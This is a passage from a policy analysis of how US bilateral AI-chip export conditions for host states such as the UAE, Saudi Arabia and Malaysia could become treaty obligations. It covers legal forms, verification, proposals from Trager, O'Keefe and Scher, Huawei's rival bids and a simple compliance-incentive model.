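Remote access is harder to safeguard, because nuclear inspectors never had to check whether someone on another continent was using the material. The nearest precedent in the Montreal Protocol is a proposal to restrict imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A model trained on rented chips is likewise made with the chips but does not contain them, so an agreement on chips would have to control the rental itself, using customer records as well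 as inventories.

Most computing work is commercial and confidential. An IAEA inspector can measure uranium without reading a company's private documents, but an inspector checking what a data center was running might need access to the confidential data of thousands of customers. Reporting large rentals of computing power to a national agency would be less intrusive.

The UAE's nuclear agreement bans any military purpose but allows a military base to draw electricity from a grid that a reactor supplies. Negotiators of a chip agreement could likewise allow an army's payroll software but ban its weapons research, although these uses would be much harder to separate because the same chips can do both.

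AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and already had staff and procedures when the NPT took effect in 1970. A first agreement on chips could work without a new organization if it copied the fallback in the UAE's nuclear agreement, which admits the supplier's inspectors but lets the host object to particular individuals. An independent body would be better at settling disputes, since a host has little reason to trust a finding by the government that controls its chip supply.

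American dominance of the chip supply is the largest political obstacle to a treaty. In 2009 the UAE could choose among American, French and Korean reactor companies, which gave the United States a reason to offer dependable terms. A host state that wants the best AI chips has no comparable choice today, so the United States can get many of the promises it wants from host states without binding itself. Taiwan's status is a practical problem, because it makes the chips but is not a member of the United Nations and probably could not sign a treaty open to all states. It is not a party to the Montreal Protocol, but it follows the Protocol's controls, and it has its own 123 agreement with the United States.

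## Rewriting host-state commitments as treaty obligations

BIS gave exporters three days' warning before its November 2026 rule took effect. By November 26, Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Governments in the region could protest, but the old rules had not been guaranteed for any set period. A treaty could provide that guarantee, but the governments would have to accept firmer obligations in return.

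### What would change in law

A treaty would let more governments complain about a breach. The UAE made its publicly known promises about chips to the United States, so only the United States can hold it to them. If twenty states, including Japan and Malaysia, had signed a treaty containing the same promises, Japan could demand an explanation from the UAE when chips went missing there, and Malaysia could demand one from the United States when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused a license.

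A treaty would also be harder to leave. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can now change a country's status by publishing a rule. Under the law of treaties, largely codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state must keep an agreement until it leaves on the agreed terms or has a legally recognized reason not to comply, such as a serious breach by the other side. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A chip treaty could allow immediate suspension after large-scale diversion and require a year's notice in other cases.

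Disputes would need a procedure that the supplier does not control. The United States has long argued in trade cases that no tribunal may review its security measures, so it would probably not accept a court that could order it to ship chips. It might accept a panel that only establishes facts, such as how many chips are missing and whether the host investigated.

Host states would also want the treaty to impose duties on the supplier. The most valuable would be a duty to approve, within a fixed time, any license application that meets published conditions. The supplier could also promise to give reasons for refusals, to give notice of new thresholds, and not to demand investment in exchange for a security approval.

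Even then, BIS could publish a rule that broke the treaty. US courts generally do not enforce this kind of treaty unless Congress has passed a law to implement it, and under US law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. The host would still have a claim against the US government under international law, which would be less valuable than the chips but would improve on its current position.

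### Choosing a legal form

In international law, any written agreement that governments intend to be legally binding is a treaty. In American constitutional law, the word covers only agreements that need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The United States can therefore take on treaty obligations under international law without a Senate vote.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Binding in international law? | Example |
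|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration or memorandum | The president or a department | No | Pax Silica; the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes | The 1981 accords that ended the Iran hostage crisis |
| Executive agreement under an act of Congress | The president, on terms that Congress has set | Yes | The UAE's nuclear agreement |
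| Treaty in the constitutional sense | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Governments can sign a declaration quickly, even while they are still arguing about the details. But President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 without breaking any treaty, and a declaration would give a host state planning a ten-year data center no better protection.

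The Senate route gives an agreement the most political weight, but it is slow and often fails. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been before the Senate since 1994, despite support from presidents of both parties. Senate consent doesn't make a treaty permanent either. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, on six months' notice and without a Senate vote.

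An executive agreement made on the president's own authority binds the United States in international law as firmly as a treaty approved by the Senate. It can also create a tribunal to settle disputes, as the 1981 accords with Iran did. That tribunal has decided thousands of claims. However, Congress could undermine a chip agreement it had no part in, for instance by passing a stricter export law.

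The most practical form is probably the one used for nuclear trade. Congress would pass a law listing what every chip agreement must contain, and each agreement would go to Congress for review before it took effect. Members who object to secret terms could then read them. The bill would also need only ordinary majorities to pass, though a president who prefers to bargain freely might veto it.

### The commitments, clause by clause

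The wording in the fourth column below is illustrative, and an annex would define "large".

| Commitment | Duty now | Who performs it | Treaty version | How to verify it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Conditions in US approvals, mostly unpublished | Data-center company | "Each party shall require large data centers to meet the standard in Annex A and shall not seize their chips or model weights." | Yearly audits, with results sent to all parties | The host's own intelligence service may be a threat |
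| KYC checks | Tracing customers' owners under the US remote-access rule | Operator and chip seller | "Each party shall require operators to identify the ultimate parent of every large customer and report the rental to a national agency." | Agencies compare reports and audit a sample | Privacy and bank secrecy laws |
| Ownership limits | American ownership for some buyers; exclusion of Chinese parents | Company and shareholders | "Each party shall prevent investors from states that have not accepted these duties from controlling a large data center." | Review of shares, loans, vetoes and operating contracts | Defining control; Chinese opposition |
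| Domestic export controls | General promises against diversion; Malaysia's permit rule | The state | "Each party shall license all imports and exports of advanced AI chips and prosecute unlicensed trade." | Match the exporter's records with the importer's | Weak customs services; open borders within customs unions |
| Inspection | Visits by US officers, with the host's consent | BIS and the host government | "Each party shall admit inspectors within 48 hours to any place that holds declared chips or that evidence suggests holds undeclared ones." | A public record of requests and refusals | Military sites and trade secrets |

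The first two treaty versions turn a company's duty into a state's duty to regulate the company. The state is then responsible for having a law and enforcing it, but not for every missing rack. If thieves took 72 chips from a well-run site in Johor and the police investigated properly, Malaysia would have met its obligation. If officials ignored the report, Malaysia would be in breach, even if the operator had done everything right.

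The ownership clause would change current practice most, because it excludes certain owners without requiring American ones. G42 could stay Emirati, but American officials would lose the condition they attached to its approval and would have to rely more on inspections and customer records.

A matching article for the supplier might read, "Each supplier party shall approve within 60 days any license application that meets the conditions in Annex B." A second sentence would let the supplier suspend deliveries immediately if it had evidence of diversion, but for no longer than 90 days unless the panel confirmed the evidence. No American administration would sign without this exception, but if it had no time limit, the supplier would be as free to stop deliveries as it is today.

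The methods in the fifth column are less ready than the legal language. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on the ability to check how chips are used after sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities. A treaty would initially lack them too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are more optimistic. They examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what, which BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. They expect these checks to help monitor future international agreements too.

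#### Time and money for poorer hosts

A government can start counting chips and admitting inspectors on the day the treaty takes effect, so those duties need no grace period. Two years would be reasonable for export controls, because parliament has to pass a law and customs officers need training and a database. Ownership screening could follow the same timetable, as long as no hostile investor could buy a stake in the meantime.

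Chip deliveries could grow as the host puts its commitments into law and applies them. For example, it might import the equivalent of 5,000 H100s a year at first and 25,000 once the law was in force. The cap would end when inspectors had confirmed that officials were applying the law. This would give the government a reason to finish early and would limit the damage if it never did.

A 0.5 percent levy on chip sales could pay for the inspectors. It would raise $5 million from a $1 billion order, which is about the size of Humain's. Four hundred inspections a year at an assumed $20,000 each would cost $8 million, so two such orders would cover them. Customs systems in poorer countries would need additional money. The rich hosts would pay most of the levy, which is reasonable because they would have most of the chips.

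### Proposals for treaties built on chips

Several researchers have proposed agreements that would use access to chips to make states regulate AI. They are more concerned about dangerous AI systems than about smuggling, so their proposals would require more of a host state than the US government does. No group of states appears to have adopted any of the proposals.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, much as international bodies already assess countries' aviation safety and money-laundering controls. A certified state would license the training of the most powerful models, the firms that train them and data centers with more than roughly 1,000 chips. To keep its license, a data center would have to account for every chip it bought, protect the models it held, refuse to serve unlicensed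 developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, states might have to write these restrictions into domestic law to be certified. The penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to organize to prevent them. Trager and colleagues admit that the design is brittle, because if a few large markets left, others could follow.

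The organization could monitor companies directly as a service for poorer hosts. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips. BIS could reject a host's application for other reasons even if the host had passed every law on the list, so hosts still couldn't predict whether they would receive chips.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies offer a package of three commitments. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

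The benefits might include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, training for officials or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, then withdraw and keep them. Reserved capacity in another member's data center would avoid this risk, but many host states want the data center on their own soil. O'Keefe proposes no inspection timetable or formula for dividing the benefits.

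**Halting the most dangerous work.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold that BIS used in January 2025. (An earlier draft with a similar aim, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.)

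A host state would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Five GB300s would exceed that limit. The host would register the clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. It would accept continuous monitoring of how the chips were used, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. Before withdrawing, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

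| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host must do | License models, AI firms and large data centers | Regulate advanced AI; help keep chips from non-members | Declare all but the smallest clusters; accept constant monitoring |
| What the host receives | Certification and access to markets | A share of AI's benefits | Presumed approval for chip purchases from other members |
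| Who checks | An international organization | International experts and other members | An international body, plus the United States and China |
| Penalty | Loss of trade | Expulsion and loss of hardware | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military action |

Scher and colleagues' draft is the harshest of the three, but it offers host states the firmest promise of supply. It gives chip sales between members a presumption of approval, which no host can now get from Washington in treaty form. But members could use the chips only for permitted work, so they would be of little use to a Gulf state hoping to train its own leading model.

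The hosts would also have little say. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Two governments could then change Malaysia's obligations, whereas now one can.

The draft's dispute procedure would be useful even in a more modest agreement. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If two governments disagree about whether missing chips were stolen or destroyed, they must exchange evidence within a week, and inspectors acceptable to both can then examine the site. In the draft, the council decides who is right, but a more modest agreement could leave that to a neutral panel.

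Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Work in 2026 has often dealt with the technical problem instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, classifies ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. This classification would help negotiators of any of these texts, but it doesn't give governments a reason to start negotiating.

### Would host states accept?

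Since January 2025, a data center company in Malaysia has faced a published cap that BIS never enforced, reports of a new restriction that was not imposed in 2025, and a license requirement that came 16 months later with almost no warning. Its lenders would charge lower interest rates if the rules were stable. Even a strict rule would be useful to them if changing it required a year's notice.

The value of a treaty to a host depends on the access to chips it already has. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia need licenses, so they could gain a right to approval on published terms. The UAE government and the American companies there can already import chips without licenses or a published quantity limit. They would give up some of that freedom in return for an assurance that BIS could not suddenly end it. G42 would probably value the assurance more than the Emirati army would, because G42's approval lapses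 in April 2027.

The most common complaint would be about unequal duties. If inspectors could enter a data center in Riyadh but not one in Virginia, Saudi officials would call the treaty a license for American dominance. Allies could object too. A Hudson Institute commentary criticized the AI Diffusion Framework's tiers on the grounds that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies, and a treaty with separate classes of members would revive that argument.

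The United States could fairly easily accept similar obligations, at least for commercial sites, by opening some American data centers to inspection and reporting large rentals there. It already allows the IAEA to inspect civilian nuclear facilities under a voluntary arrangement, which it offered in the 1960s partly to show other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. These steps would also close the gap that lets a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia without a license. The parties would still be unequal, since only the United States could withhold the chips.

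Host governments would also have to accept duties towards one another. Saudi Arabia could ask to see evidence about missing chips in the UAE, and the UAE could ask about Saudi customers. Because the two are rivals, each may be much less willing to answer such requests than to make them.

### What Washington would lose and gain

A treaty that promised chips to every state that met the same conditions would stop the United States from asking each host for whatever it could get, including investment, support in a war and a promise not to buy from Huawei. It would also take away much of the leverage that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using to make deals with geopolitical swing states.

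A duty to approve every qualifying order would also make it harder to limit quantities. CNAS (2025) supported data center partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but called for safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. Under such a duty, a host with enough money and electricity could overtake the United States while meeting all the security conditions. American negotiators would probably insist on an annual limit for each country, which would bring back the quotas that many governments resented in the Framework.

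In return, the United States would get help with enforcement. BIS has roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, while the hosts have thousands of customs and police officers. A treaty would require Malaysia to keep a register of chip importers, which it now lacks, and Singapore and Thailand to share theirs. Officials could then follow a shipment across borders without starting new negotiations with each government.

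A treaty could also keep security duties in force after a host no longer needed licenses. American officials' behavior since May 2025 makes it doubtful that they want this more than freedom to bargain.

### The other suppliers

The United States relies on other countries to make advanced AI chips. O'Keefe writes that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 percent of them, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print their finest patterns, and that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory, and Japanese companies provide essential materials and equipment.

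These governments follow American chip controls partly because American law applies to their companies anyway. A treaty would give them a formal say. O'Keefe expects that they may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". In August 2025, for example, BIS announced that it would withdraw the validated end user status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. The two South Korean companies had relied on that status to get American equipment.

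They also have reasons to be wary of provoking China. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car factories in several countries ran short of parts. Japan had trouble getting Chinese rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010. Both governments might prefer a treaty that applied the same security conditions to every buyer rather than naming China. South Korea also has an interest in neutral wording because its companies still own factories in China.

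Taiwan's problem is how to take part in the treaty at all. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which the IAEA checks Taiwanese sites through an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan could declare that it would follow the chip treaty and accept visits to its factories. It would then have some of the treaty's heaviest duties but no vote, and Beijing might still object.

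If Taiwan stayed out, the treaty could work for a while through American control over TSMC's exports. Other members would then depend on the same unilateral power that the treaty was meant to limit.

### China's chips and China's own organization

The ownership clause in the table is formally neutral, since China could escape it by accepting the same duties. But if China accepted inspections and customer reporting, it would expect to buy the chips. The United States restricts those sales because it does not want China to have the computing power, and better safeguards would not remove that objection. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open, while Scher and colleagues make it central because a worldwide halt to dangerous training cannot work without it.

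China can also offer hosts an alternative. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei bid in August 2026 to build data centers for the Egyptian government, and that the US State Department began to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei offered to build the data centers in 12 months with 2,008 of its Ascend chips, including 1,408 of the new Ascend 950 chips for training and 600 others for running models. Adeli (2026) notes in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the deal would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips.

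Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) reports that all 2,008 chips together would equal only a few hundred of Nvidia's best, and that Huawei had tried and failed for more than a year to win customers in the Gulf and South-East Asia. A few hundred chips is about 1 percent of the number in Humain's published approval.

It is not clear who will build the Egyptian centers. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September and agreed with President Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. But Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, considers the Americans more successful. If so, Egypt used a Chinese bid to get a better American one, and other host states will have noticed that.

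Malaysia was considering Huawei chips at about the same time for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026) writes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the chip was the older Ascend 910C and that the government had announced no decision. Сизов (2026) says in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that a purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, although Huawei's remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei was also considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

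China has meanwhile created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing it there on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. China's legislature voted on November 6 to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organization had 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to approve the agreement.

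The organization's stated aims are too general to compete with a treaty on chip security, and China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South. Xinhua lists Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the first signatories, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil. Four months later BIS named Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks, though nothing published connects this to their signing. These three governments now belong to an organization in which China can offer them AI assistance, while they need American licenses for their chips.

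A chip treaty would be easier for host states to join if it covered advanced chips from any country, as Malaysia's permit rule does. Huawei's chips in Kuala Lumpur would then have to meet the same security standard and appear in the same register as Nvidia's. The United States would have to tolerate some Chinese hardware in member states, but it would know where it was.

### When keeping the agreement pays

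A host state has a material reason to comply if the loss it can expect from being caught is larger than its gain from a breach:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* the loss that follows and *G* the gain. Suppose a government could gain $300 million by letting a large shipment go to a forbidden buyer. If caught, it would lose access to new chips for three years. Those chips would be worth $1 billion a year to its economy, so *L* is $3 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $600 million, which is more than the gain, so the government does better by complying.

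A second supplier reduces *L*. If Huawei could replace a share *s* of the value of the lost chips, the condition becomes *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *G*. With the same invented numbers:

| Share replaced by the second supplier | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does compliance pay? | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $600 million | Yes | More than 10% |
| 30% | $2.1 billion | $420 million | Yes | More than 14% |
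| 50% | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Break-even | More than 20% |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | $240 million | No | More than 25% |
| 80% | $0.6 billion | $120 million | No | More than 50% |

For Humain or G42, *s* is now close to zero, since even Huawei's entire Egyptian bid would replace little of what they plan to buy. For a government that wants one modest national cloud, Huawei may already be able to replace most of the loss. The second supplier therefore weakens a treaty first among small hosts, which are also likely to be inspected least often.

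The calculation assumes that the supplier punishes every breach it discovers. If it punished only half of them, the expected loss would fall from $600 million to $300 million, and compliance would no longer be profitable, even without Huawei. A treaty could help by making the penalty automatic after a finding by the panel, as certification does in Trager and colleagues' design. It could also weaken enforcement if an American president used a slow panel as an excuse to ignore an ally's breach.

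Officials' incentives can also differ from their government's. A customs official who takes a $1 million bribe keeps all of it and bears almost none of the country's $3 billion loss. The relevant penalty for that official is prison, so the duty to prosecute matters as much as the threat to stop deliveries. Other breaches bring the state no revenue. A ministry that never hires inspectors saves a few million dollars and avoids some political trouble, and money and training may do more to prevent that kind of breach than a larger penalty would.

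Hosts would likewise put less trust in the United States' promise to supply chips if it could break that promise without losing anything. They could hardly fine the United States, but the treaty could release them from some of their own duties, such as restrictions on Chinese investors, for as long as it withheld chips without a permitted reason. This threat also becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows.

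### The case for keeping bilateral bargains

Supporters of bilateral bargains can fairly say that the United States is still learning what to control. If it had made its January 2025 policy a treaty, it would now be bound by country caps and controls on model weights that it has since abandoned. Negotiators would also have written little about remote access, which became a central concern only later. An agency can correct such mistakes because it can change its rules in a week.

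Bilateral deals can also be tailored to each host. Data centers in the UAE need air defense, while Malaysia needs to know who imports its chips. A single treaty covering both countries might be too vague to meet either need. To get fifty governments to sign, negotiators would probably weaken the inspection clause until the least willing one accepted it. And as long as no other country can supply comparable chips in quantity, the United States can refuse a suspicious order without having to convince a treaty panel.

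Most of these objections are stronger reasons to make a treaty flexible than to reject one. Thresholds can go in an annex that members revise every year. A schedule for each country can add air defense or customs work to a common minimum, and an emergency clause can let the supplier stop a suspicious shipment. The concern that the text would be weak is more serious. The best protection is probably to begin with a few states that accept real inspections, as Trager and colleagues suggest for their own plan.

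The argument about leverage still applies after these changes. If every host that met the published conditions received chips, Washington could no longer trade them for investment or support in a war, which would weaken American diplomacy. But granting exceptions in such trades also weakens security, because a host that can obtain chips by promising investment has less reason to spend money on customs inspectors.

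The United States would benefit from an early agreement. It can ask for the strictest terms while hosts have no other supplier of advanced chips, and a treaty would keep those terms in force after Huawei became a serious competitor. Host governments can also foresee that competition and may decide to wait for it. Washington would then have to offer them something for signing early, most obviously a dependable supply of chips during the shortage.

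The United States could test the idea without a large conference by offering Saudi Arabia and Malaysia executive agreements with the same published security terms, the same time limit for licenses and a promise that neither would get worse terms than the other. If both governments passed the laws and admitted the inspectors, the shared text could become the first draft of a wider treaty. If they refused even with a supply promise, the case for separate bargains would be much stronger.
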